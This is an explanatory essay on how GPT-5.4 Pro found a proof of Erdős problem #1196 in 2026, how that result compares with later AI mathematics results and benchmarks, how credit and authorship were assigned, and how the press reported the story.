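**Experts had tried it.** Lichtman had worked on #1196 for years, so the problem wasn't neglected. Scientific American gave this as one way the result differed from earlier AI solutions. But few others had worked on it as persistently, and the best earlier bound, 1.399, came from a paper whose main aim was to prove #164.

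**The method for #1196 was new to the area.** Someone following the literature closely could have found the proof of #728. On #1196, following the literature would have led them towards the Mertens chain, which was the wrong direction.

**The model needed little human help.** This distinguishes #1196 less, because DeepMind's agent also worked without guidance. The attempt was unusual in how much outsiders could find out about it. Price's prompt is public and anyone could pay for the model, so other people could repeat the attempt.

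Within three weeks, the method used for #1196 had settled three other open conjectures, and Chojecki soon used similar ideas on #858. Scientific American noted that such wider uses were hard to find among other recent AI successes in mathematics.

The proof was also short enough for a person to check. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages from people who had asked an AI to write and verify a proof. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. If GPT-5.4 Pro had spread the same idea over 150 pages, Lichtman might never have found it.

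### The unit distance conjecture

Five weeks after Price's session, OpenAI announced a result that surpassed #1196 on most of these tests. The problem, #90 on Bloom's site, is to find the largest number of pairs among N points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, Devlin gives the example of nine points, which form 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

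In 1946 Erdős used a grid with carefully chosen spacing to get more than N^(1 + c/log log N) pairs, for some constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as N grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, and most mathematicians who looked at the problem agreed.

An internal OpenAI model found an arrangement that does. The construction starts with a highly symmetrical lattice in a higher-dimensional space, where many pairs of points are the same distance apart, and maps the lattice down to the plane. For large N, the arrangement has at least a fixed multiple of N^(1 + ε) such pairs, with ε about 6.24 · 10⁻³⁸.

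That is enough to refute the conjecture, but the gain is tiny. The factor N^ε reaches 2 only when N has about 5 · 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, who also helped explain the proof of #1196, raised ε to 0.014, so that N^ε reaches 2 when N is about 3 · 10²¹.

Mathematicians had written many papers on the unit distance problem, far more than on #1196. Its solution also drew on a more distant field, algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to it before. Devlin credits the model with working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known approaches until one produced a counterexample. GPT-5.4 Pro also looked for counterexamples to #1196, but that conjecture was true.

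The result soon led to others. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture says that, for any finite set of numbers, the collection of all sums of pairs or the collection of all products of pairs must be nearly as large as the square of the set's size. The group found sets of real numbers for which both collections are smaller than this. The question remained open for whole numbers.

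The two cases differ most in how much the public knows about the attempt. According to eWeek, OpenAI found the disproof while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, without targeting this one. Unlike GPT-5.4 Pro, which was used for #1196, that model wasn't available for outsiders to run.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 solved #119, a question about polynomials whose roots all lie on the unit circle, with a one-page proof. So #1196 wasn't the only old question with a short solution that people had missed. The proof of #119 also reminded Bloom of #1196.

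It is less clear where Bloom places #1196. He and Adamczewski name three AI solutions as clear exceptions to the pattern of obscure problems and routine methods: those to the unit distance problem and two questions about graphs, #146 and #183. Their list omits #1196, but it gives only the most notable cases. Bloom also estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the highest calibre by August 2026, which could include one or two he didn't name.

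### A test on 68 problems

Bloom chose the conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems, two of which supply more than one. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access, for at most $300.

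Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

They also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. These don't count towards its score, but they brought the number of conjectures it had resolved to five:

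| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | If all the subsets of a set of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if removing very few links makes any finite part of it two-colourable? | No, if "very few" is strict enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
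| #126 | Must the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers involve many more than log n different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Must a graph with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Can every fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2 occur as a growth rate in a standard problem about forbidden graphs? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The oldest of these problems is #1, which Erdős posed in 1931, aged 18, and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős believed that nobody could improve on the powers of 2 by more than a constant factor. Astra proved that, for suitable large n, the largest member of a set of n numbers with this property can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

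Astra succeeded in every repeated attempt on #74 and #126, and Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each. It failed in all 172 complete attempts on 56 other conjectures. Only three conjectures gave mixed results. Success therefore depended much more on the problem than on luck in a particular run. The same seems true of #1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved in eight of ten further runs.

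The benchmark also suggests that #1196 was easier than the problems Bloom chose. GPT-5.5, which is newer than the model Price used, failed on all 68. The comparison isn't exact, because Adamczewski and Bloom didn't test GPT-5.4 Pro, and Price's model could answer in ordinary mathematical English.

Requiring a proof in Lean can make it much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance disproof as an example. The written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model that found such a proof within the benchmark's budget could still score nothing for it. #1196 would have suited the format much better, since its proof is short and relies on classical theorems.

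First Proof, the test on unpublished research questions, avoids this difficulty by using human referees. For its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten new problems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 answers without knowing who or what had written them. Tao reports in his lecture essay that seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that needed no more than minor revisions. Models available that spring could therefore often prove results that research mathematicians needed, even though most of the problems on Bloom's list were beyond them.

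### Tao's criticisms of announced successes

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao criticised most public evidence about AI in mathematics for not coming from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom group his criticisms into four shortcomings and add a fifth. Price's result does well on some of these points and badly on others.

This comparison is subject to reporting bias, because people announce successes more readily than failures. It is not known how many of Price's own attempts failed, and the repeat runs give a success rate only for #1196.

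Announcements of AI solutions often leave out the number of attempts and the computing power used. Price made one attempt, and its length is known to the second, but ChatGPT doesn't show what a run costs OpenAI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that rate, Price's 80 minutes would cost about $40 to $400.

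Skilled users can steer a model towards an answer, and outsiders can't judge how much they did so if the conversation stays private. This is less of a concern for #1196 than for the other problems, because Price's short prompt was the only guidance the model had.

An AI proof may be contaminated, meaning that the model's training data contained the solution or most of it. Nobody has found an earlier proof of #1196. But Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum, from reproducing a known proof to recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research. The #1196 proof is clearly at the recombination end.

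Nobody can tell when AI first became able to solve a problem without testing different models on it. For #1196, there is little evidence beyond one Hacker News user's failed attempt with ChatGPT's free plan. An earlier model might have found the proof if prompted in the right way.

OpenAI's own announcements have had different weaknesses. On 1 August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports results from an internal version of Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Most of the results came with proofs in Lean, so their correctness was less of a concern. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each result, but not how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

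### The results of autumn 2026

In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It also disclosed how many problems it had given its model, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports was about 4,000. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the event was nicknamed the "Mathpocalypse".

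Gavin Leech, who had supplied the running times for the repeat runs on #1196, analysed the release with two colleagues. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model attempted. Of the 372, 42% had a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. It published prompts for only ten, so outsiders know less about how most of these proofs arose than about how the #1196 proof did.

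The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Leech and colleagues. That is little more than twice as long as Price's run. Within six months of Price's proof making headlines in April, a company could produce proofs of that kind by the hundred.

The best results in the release were far deeper than #1196. One concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

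The release also solved many of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, by any method and at any cost. Bloom had estimated three to five problems of this calibre for the whole period before August. The 3% score therefore describes what Astra could do in one attempt for $300 in late summer and greatly understates what AI had achieved by the end of October.

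On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers that every step was valid. The result is one of the tools that Price and his co-authors had thought they might need to improve the error term in #1196.

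People contributed more to this proof than Price did to his. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account.

Mathematically, #1196 is now a minor result beside these, but it is much better understood than most of them. Specialists had written a readable account of it within three weeks. Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a conventional paper to explain it, and nobody can read its 17 million lines of Lean. For Astra's five solutions in FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom wrote the first explanations as placeholders until experts could prepare full papers.

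## Who gets credit for the proof

No AI system is an author of the joint paper, although a model found the first proof of its main theorem. On his page for #1196, Bloom names GPT-5.4 Pro as the solver, with Price in brackets as the person who prompted it, and thanks Price on a separate line. He cites the eight authors only for an account of the proof and the method. In his blog post, Tao attributes the solution to "an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)", crediting Price, the fifth author, with the query.

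Price is fifth only because the names are in alphabetical order, as is usual in mathematics, so the order doesn't show who did most of the work. Boris Alexeev, Kevin Barreto, Yanyang Li and Jared Duker Lichtman come before him, and Jibran Iqbal Shah, Quanyu Tang and Terence Tao come after. Will Sawin and George Lowther contributed ideas to the work on the invariant weight ν but are not listed as authors, possibly by choice.

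Credit for AI proofs was already confusing in January. Varsity called #728 the first open problem that AI had solved fully autonomously, then named Barreto as the mathematician who solved it.

### The AI disclosure

The joint paper's section on acknowledgments and AI use covers most of the theorems one by one. It attributes the initial proof of #1196 to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro and links to the chat, but doesn't name Price. For #164 the authors specify what people contributed, but for the odd Banks–Martin theorem and the theorem about the prime 2 they write only that a model assisted or helped, which leaves the extent of its contribution unclear.

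ChatGPT also did smaller jobs. It wrote code for several of the paper's images, searched for relevant literature and proofread the text.

The statement that people wrote and reviewed the final proofs shows who is responsible for the text, but it doesn't change where the idea for #1196 came from. Readers can check the entry for #1196 against the public chat, but the section links to no such record for the other theorems, so for those they have to rely on the authors' account of how the work was divided.

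### Why the model is not an author

The authors posted their paper on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. Under arXiv's rules, authors should not list a generative AI tool as an author, and they must report any significant use of such tools. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of its contents, including anything an AI tool wrote.

Mathematics journals from large publishers have similar rules. In 2023 Cambridge University Press, which published Lichtman's proof of #164, ruled that an AI tool can't be an author because authors must be accountable for their work. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Number Theory*, also excluded AI tools from authorship that year.

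Responsibility is an awkward test here. GPT-5.4 Pro found the argument, but it can't take responsibility for the proof or publish a correction if someone finds a mistake. Price could do both, but posting the output under his name alone would have made him fully responsible for a proof he needed his co-authors to check. Researchers in many fields rely on co-authors in this way, although arXiv's rule makes each of them individually responsible for the whole paper.

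In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who don't check what an AI tool has written. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), they face an immediate one-year ban if the evidence is "incontrovertible". The Next Web lists examples such as references to publications that don't exist and a chatbot's remarks left in the text. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. The examples don't include bad writing, so a correct but poorly written proof like the one Price received would not be an obvious target.

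Unlike a paper, an entry on Bloom's site doesn't need anyone to sign it, so Bloom can name a model as the solver without implying that the model is accountable for anything.

### The model and its makers

The argument for crediting the model is that nobody gave it a mathematical idea. If a student had sent Lichtman the same pages, mathematicians would have credited the student with the theorem, however badly written the proof was. Devlin likewise wrote that a graduate student who had produced the unit distance result would now be a celebrity. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, took that result as evidence that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas".

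The rules on authorship don't refute this argument, because a person can deserve credit for a discovery without being able to answer for it. A mathematician who dies before publishing a proof can't respond to questions either, but still gets credit for the theorem. A better objection is that credit is partly a reward, and a model has no career to benefit from it. Naming the model is still useful, because anyone who wants to repeat the result needs to know which version to run.

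OpenAI deserves credit for building a model that could produce this proof. But credit for a general tool is different from credit for one theorem, and there is no sign that anyone at the company chose #1196 or guided the run. A telescope maker doesn't get credit for each comet found with its telescope. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because GPT-5.4 Pro did far more of the work than a telescope does.

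### Price's share

The proof would not have appeared that April day without Price, who chose the problem, wrote a prompt that worked and sent the answer to someone who could find experts to check it.

The later runs suggest that someone else would soon have found a proof. Eight of Arb Research's ten attempts ended with a claimed proof. If the true success rate is 80%, two people who each tried once would have had a 96% chance of getting at least one proof. Even if no other outsider had tried, OpenAI might have found one, because it ran a stronger model on about 4,000 open problems for its October release and #1196 would have been an obvious candidate. Price therefore probably brought the result forward by between a few weeks and six months.

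Price still deserves some of the credit. Arb Research knew that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve #1196 because he had already shown it. Its success rate measures how easy the proof was to get once someone had picked the right problem, but Price had to pick the problem without knowing that the model could solve it. Mathematicians also don't usually deny someone credit because another person would have made the same discovery. Newton gets credit for calculus even though Leibniz would have developed it without him.

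Price is harder to credit with good judgement in choosing the problem, because he didn't know what it was. He is best described as the person who first obtained the proof and passed it on, which is close to what Bloom conveys with his brackets. His authorship of the joint paper suggests a larger role, because the paper also contains five other theorems, but an author list has no category for someone who obtained the central proof from a machine.

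### The people who recognised and explained it

Until Barreto and the specialists read the proof, it existed only in a chat, and its only reader couldn't judge it. Gradient Flow's *An AI Math Breakthrough and the New Division of Labor* makes a similar point about the unit distance paper. The model found the approach, but people verified and improved its work, so it did not produce the final paper alone. For #1196, people also recognised that the older proofs had used a Markov chain without naming it, which made it much easier to see what else the new method could prove.

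This is a strong claim to credit for the method in its present form, but a weaker one for the theorem itself, because the argument was already correct when Lichtman read it. The Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, is a precedent. Grigori Perelman posted terse proofs in 2002 and 2003, and several teams then spent years writing out the details. Mathematicians value that work but credit Perelman with the theorem.

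By the same standard, GPT-5.4 Pro deserves the credit for first proving #1196, and the eight authors and other forum participants deserve it for making the proof understandable. Credit for the later theorems should be divided differently. On #164, for example, people supplied the chain itself, the same kind of contribution that the model made to #1196.

### The earlier mathematicians

The model could combine the LYM inequality, Mertens' theorems and the von Mangoldt function only because mathematicians had discovered and published them. The Washington Post (2026) reported that many mathematicians see AI as a commercial technology that often fails to credit the sources of its ideas. On this problem, many of the repeat runs gave some credit by naming their approach after Lubell. The joint paper gives much more credit, with 47 references that include the original papers by Sperner, Yamamoto,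 Meshalkin, Lubell and Stanley.

Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi also supplied the question. They thought the sum was worth bounding and guessed the right answer, and an account that credits only Price and the model leaves them out. Bloom asks anyone who refers to #1196 to cite Erdős's original sources, and gives a separate format for acknowledging the site.

Citing published work doesn't settle whether a company should ask before using it to build a product. Gradient Flow describes both credit and consent as unsettled for the unit distance proof, which drew on ideas from several research groups. The problem is less acute for #1196 because the proof's main ingredients are decades old, and any mathematician may use Mertens' theorems without asking permission. The proof also avoided the approach of Lichtman, who might seem to have the best grounds for complaint because he had spent years on the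 question. He told the BBC that he was happy to see the proof.

### The debate after the unit distance result

OpenAI's announcement of 20 May brought these questions to a much wider group of mathematicians. Hulick (2026) wrote in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result was correct but challenged how mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

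In June a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians of mathematics responded with a declaration. Scientific American reported that its main recommendations were to disclose the use of AI, have every paper peer-reviewed and make competition between universities and companies fairer, for instance through public funding and legal resources.

The work on #1196 already met the first recommendation unusually well, because the chat was public and the paper had its own AI disclosure. It had not met the second when the paper came out. It compares well with the unit distance result on fairness, because people outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.4 Pro.

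Peer review matters for credit as well as for correctness. Gradient Flow reports that Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, warned that one success should not hide how often AI systems produce plausible but wrong arguments. If people could claim a theorem by being the first to post a model's output, they would have a reason to post many unchecked proofs and leave others to find the correct ones. Price avoided this by going to Barreto and calling his result a "supposed" solution.

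Ochigame of Leiden University, who co-wrote the declaration, suggested to The Washington Post that mathematicians may come to put more emphasis on setting research directions, creating new techniques and judging the depth of ideas. If credit shifted in the same way, more of it for #1196 would go to the three mathematicians who posed the question and to the people who saw how widely the method applied.

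### Ties to AI companies

Some of the people who described the model's contribution had ties to AI companies. The joint paper lists OpenAI in San Francisco as Alexeev's address. It lists Queens' College, Cambridge, as Barreto's, but The Decoder had reported in April that he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team. The acknowledgments describe Tao's funding but don't mention either connection to OpenAI.

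Lichtman has a connection to Math, Inc., whose software produced the Lean proof of #1196. Poiroux (2025) opened a public chat, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, about the company's formal proof of the strong prime number theorem. A participant announced there that Lichtman and Jesse Han would present the result at Harvard and MIT that September. Dahme's *Why We Invested in Math Inc* names Han as chief executive and lists Lichtman as part of the team, but doesn't give Lichtman's job title or say whether he has a financial stake. Dahme's firm is an investor in the company, so this is not confirmation from Lichtman or Math, Inc. Stanford HAI's profile, *Jared Duker Lichtman*, lists only his university positions.

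Dahme also writes, in a piece promoting the investment, that Math, Inc. is the only company Tao works with. Dahme doesn't explain what the work involves.

These ties are no reason to doubt the theorem, because anyone can rerun the Lean check. The claim that the run on #1196 was autonomous doesn't depend on trust in OpenAI either, since the prompt is public. The ties matter more where there is no public record, as with the authors' account of how much GPT-5.5 Pro contributed to the Banks–Martin proof.

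## How the press told the story

The first accounts came from the people involved. Price posted the proof on Bloom's forum, and Lichtman wrote on X that it was like a new chess opening and called it a "Book Proof". News sites picked this up almost at once. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Pro Solves 60-Year-Old Erdős Problem #1196, Finds 'Book Proof'* was online by 15 April, two days after Price's session. The article is labelled "AI-Generated", so a model probably wrote much of it.

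The Decoder was more careful, using "reportedly" in its headline and "apparently" in its first sentence, and telling readers that formal verification was still under way. It didn't name Price. The article discussed whether language models can discover anything new, and suggested that existing data can contain knowledge no one has yet described.

These first reports were mainly about the model. Price became the main subject on 24 April, when Scientific American published an article by Joseph Howlett, who had also reported on AI and Erdős problems in February.

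### Scientific American and the reports that followed

Howlett interviewed Price, Tao and Lichtman for Scientific American, and most later accounts of Price's Monday afternoon are based on that article. It opens with the claim that Price "just cracked a 60-year-old problem", but later describes the problem more exactly as the question Price solved, "or prompted ChatGPT to solve".

Other sites retold the article within days. Tech and Business' *Amateur uses ChatGPT to solve 60-year-old Erdős mathematics problem* followed it so closely that it kept the phrase "just over a week ago" to date Price's post. In *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*, Landymore took every quotation about the proof from Howlett's interviews, but he added a warning, reminding readers of Kevin Weil's deleted post about old solutions that GPT-5 had found.

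Some retellings exaggerated the problem's difficulty. On 1 May, Hi-News.ru's *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026) headed its account of #1196 "The hardest problem in mathematics" (translated from Russian). Nobody who worked on the problem described it that way, and Tao had told Scientific American that it was perhaps easier than expected.

heise online did more work of its own. It explained the earlier bound and the Markov chains, reported that the proof had passed in Lean, and quoted Tao's forum comments, including the warning about survivor bias. It also reported that Bloom had described the case on X as an example of how AI can supplement and enhance human research. But its English version has Price saying "I don't even know what this problem is", where Scientific American has "I didn't know what the problem was". The change of tense makes it sound as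 if Price still didn't know. The likely cause is translation, since heise online first published the article in German and then translated it into English with software.

Scientific American corrected its article on 28 April. The editor's note lists two changes, one to the description of the Erdős sum and one to clarify Lichtman's full name, but doesn't give the earlier wording. A mistake about the sum also appears in Random Chaos' *ChatGPT Pro cracks 60-year-old Erdős problem with novel approach*, which describes #1196 as a question about a lower bound instead of an upper one. That question would be trivial, because a set with just one large number has a sum close to zero. The rest of the summary resembles Howlett's article, so the mistake may have come from the uncorrected version.

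Most of the headlines use the figure of 60 years, which counts from 1966 instead of 1968, but the difference is too small to matter in a headline.

### "Vibe maths"

Scientific American's original headline included the phrase "vibe-maths", which is still in the article's web address. The current headline says that an amateur solved the problem "by asking AI". The text still uses a version of the phrase once, in a sentence about the AI researcher who gave Price and Barreto their ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to encourage their "vibe mathing".

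The quotation marks around "vibe maths" don't show whose phrase it was, and neither Price nor Barreto uses it in the remarks that Scientific American quotes. *A 23-Year-Old Amateur Used ChatGPT to Crack a 60-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) nevertheless attributes it to Price and explains it as intuitive questioning and repeated trials.

The phrase comes from "vibe coding", which the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined in February 2025. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) summarises his idea as asking an AI assistant for code, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting any error messages back without comment. Karpathy intended this only for throwaway prototypes, but the name spread far beyond them, and Collins English Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025.

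People were applying the idea to mathematics before Price's session. On 27 March 2026 the American radio programme Science Friday interviewed Daniel Litt and the mathematician Emily Riehl for *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math*. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) also called their own work with ChatGPT "vibe-proving". According to VUB's *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, they asked whether it would develop as quickly as vibe coding had, from a helpful tool to an almost autonomous one. They stressed that people were still crucial for the final check and for closing gaps in the proof.

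The comparison with vibe coding partly fits Price, who couldn't judge the proof, much as a vibe coder doesn't read the code. His usual routine of passing answers to fresh chats is also a little like a vibe coder pasting error messages back into the chat. Quanta Magazine compares this routine with the "harnesses" that AI companies build around their models, which automate the repetition Price does by hand.

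The phrase "repeated trials" is misleading for #1196, though, because the model produced the proof in reply to the first prompt. "Vibe coding" describes what happened afterwards even less well, since Lichtman read the output closely, the forum reworked it, and Barreto had it formalised. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* gives a good reason for such care, which is that a false research claim can mislead a whole field, while a buggy prototype wastes an afternoon.

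The comparison with code also leaves out that someone who can't read a program can still run it and see whether it seems to work. Price had no such test for a proof written in ordinary mathematical English.

By November the phrase had acquired another meaning. Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences gave the title "Vibe Maths" to a section of *Calabi-Yau at 50*, in which a vibe is a mathematician's gut feeling that something is true, often long before there is a proof. In this sense Price did no vibe maths at all, because he had no feeling for the problem. The article treats him as the "notable outlier" in a year when serious mathematicians prompted nearly all the major AI results. (It also credits GPT-5.4 with the unit distance counterexample, which came from an internal OpenAI model.)

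### Did the model avoid probability?

The press struggled most to explain what was new about the proof. Smith called it "purely analytic" and reported that the model had rejected the probabilistic approach mathematicians had used since 1935. The Decoder and heise online reported almost the opposite, that the model had used Markov chains, which are random processes.

In Nature, Castelvecchi tried to combine the two accounts. Citing commenters on various platforms, he wrote that earlier attempts had begun by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, whereas GPT solved it in its original terms. He then added Tao's point that the solution implicitly linked numbers with probability. Physics World also contrasted the model's route with a probabilistic one, but wrongly described Erdős's original problem as probabilistic. The conjecture is about the size of a sum and isn't stated in terms of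 probability.

The confusion probably began on X, where Lichtman compared the usual first step, moving from analysis to probability, to a standard chess opening. Readers could easily conclude that the model hadn't used probability. But the answer Price received was built on a random chain, and "analytic" better describes the joint paper's version, which uses flows. Using probability doesn't distinguish the new proof from the old ones either, because Erdős's argument can also be written as a Markov chain.

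heise online had a similar problem with timing. It quoted Tao's first explanation of why earlier attempts had failed, so its readers learned only the version that he later revised on the forum.

### From Nature to the BBC

Castelvecchi's feature of 21 May opened with Price but covered AI across mathematics. He cited the joint paper, reported that Barreto had used Math, Inc.'s software to certify the proof, and included both Bubeck's enthusiasm and Litt's cooler opinion. His opening is more accurate than Scientific American's because he wrote that Price got ChatGPT to solve the problem.

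By the time Physics World published its article on 29 May, OpenAI had announced the unit distance result, and #1196 had become one of two examples. The article makes two errors about #1196. It places Price in the United States, though he is British. It also calls primitive sets "prime sets", which suggests sets of primes, although some primitive sets, such as {4, 6, 9}, contain no primes.

The interviews in the same article are more useful. Bloom compared mathematics with particle physics, where machines record the data. He said mathematics had never had an equivalent, and that the time it takes to prove theorems may have held it back. François Charton responded to the worry that people can't read Lean proofs. He proposed translating proofs both into and out of Lean, so that a formal proof could be turned back into a sketch for mathematicians.

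Quanta Magazine mentioned #1196 only briefly in August, and dated its resolution to the joint paper in May instead of the proof in April. But it interviewed Price and Barreto about how they worked, which earlier articles had mostly left out. Bloom told the magazine he was surprised that, until the unit distance result, most new solutions had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. He had expected more from the AI companies, which had stronger models.

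The BBC returned to the story by interviewing Lichtman. The Spanish and French versions, which appeared in September, had headlines about a mathematician who had spent seven years on a puzzle. Lichtman gave the same figure on X, but according to the text in Linternaute, he spent only the last three of those years on #1196.

The French article also quotes Price as saying that he thought up a clever question and gave it to the AI. He presumably meant his prompt, but in French it sounds as though he invented the problem, which Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had posed decades before he was born. Linternaute states that many of Erdős's more than 1,200 problems concern primitive sets, although they range over number theory, combinatorics and graph theory.

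Over five months, the leading role in press coverage had passed from the model to Price and then to Lichtman. Landymore's headline had credited the discovery to "Mathematicians". Bhattacharya gave Price the most credit in his Spectator article, *AI is revolutionising mathematics*. He wrote that Price himself had solved the problem, mainly through curiosity and a subscription, and presented this as "the outsider beating the insiders". But Price relied on insiders to find out whether he had a proof, and the model had learned its mathematics from their work.

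### Five common claims

Most of the popular claims about #1196 are partly true:

| Claim | What is right | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur solved it | Price has no advanced training, and he chose the problem and wrote the prompt | GPT-5.4 Pro found the proof, and specialists recognised that it was correct |
| One prompt was enough | The model produced the proof in reply to a single prompt | Price had months of practice and an unknown number of failures, and experts had to rewrite the output |
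| No expert could do it | Lichtman tried for years, and the best bound was about 1.399 | Few others had tried as persistently, and the proof uses tools that experts already had |
| Tao confirmed it | Tao studied the argument and helped to rewrite it | Lichtman and others also checked it, and a version passed in Lean |
| The method was wholly new | Nobody had used the von Mangoldt chain on primitive sets | The ingredients were old, and Lubell had used random chains in 1966 |

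Price was also less of a newcomer than "amateur" suggests. Varsity's profile of Barreto, published before #1196, had called Price a "hobbyist mathematician" and reported that Barreto's work had appeared in The New York Times and New Scientist. Scientific American mentioned that Price and Barreto had started the trend of giving Erdős problems to AI. Shorter retellings tended to leave this out, which made the proof look like a first attempt.

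Ludditus (2026), in *vibe solving the erdos 1196 problem*, complained that the press hadn't explained how anyone got ChatGPT to think for 80 minutes. Price didn't need a trick to get a run that long, since most of Arb Research's later runs also lasted around an hour.

Scientific American quotes Tao on the proof's significance but does not quote him saying he had verified it. Hi-News.ru reported that he had "already confirmed" the result. This is a reasonable inference from his work on the forum, but it credits him alone for work that several people shared.

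Scientific American called the method totally new "for problems of this kind", and explained that the formula was well known in related areas. Bhattacharya dropped this important qualification, writing that experts said the method appeared "genuinely new".

Lichtman wrote on X that he had often discussed the problem with the Fields medallist James Maynard and had consulted several other specialists. These experts knew of the problem and had not solved it, but few of them seem to have worked on it for years as he did.
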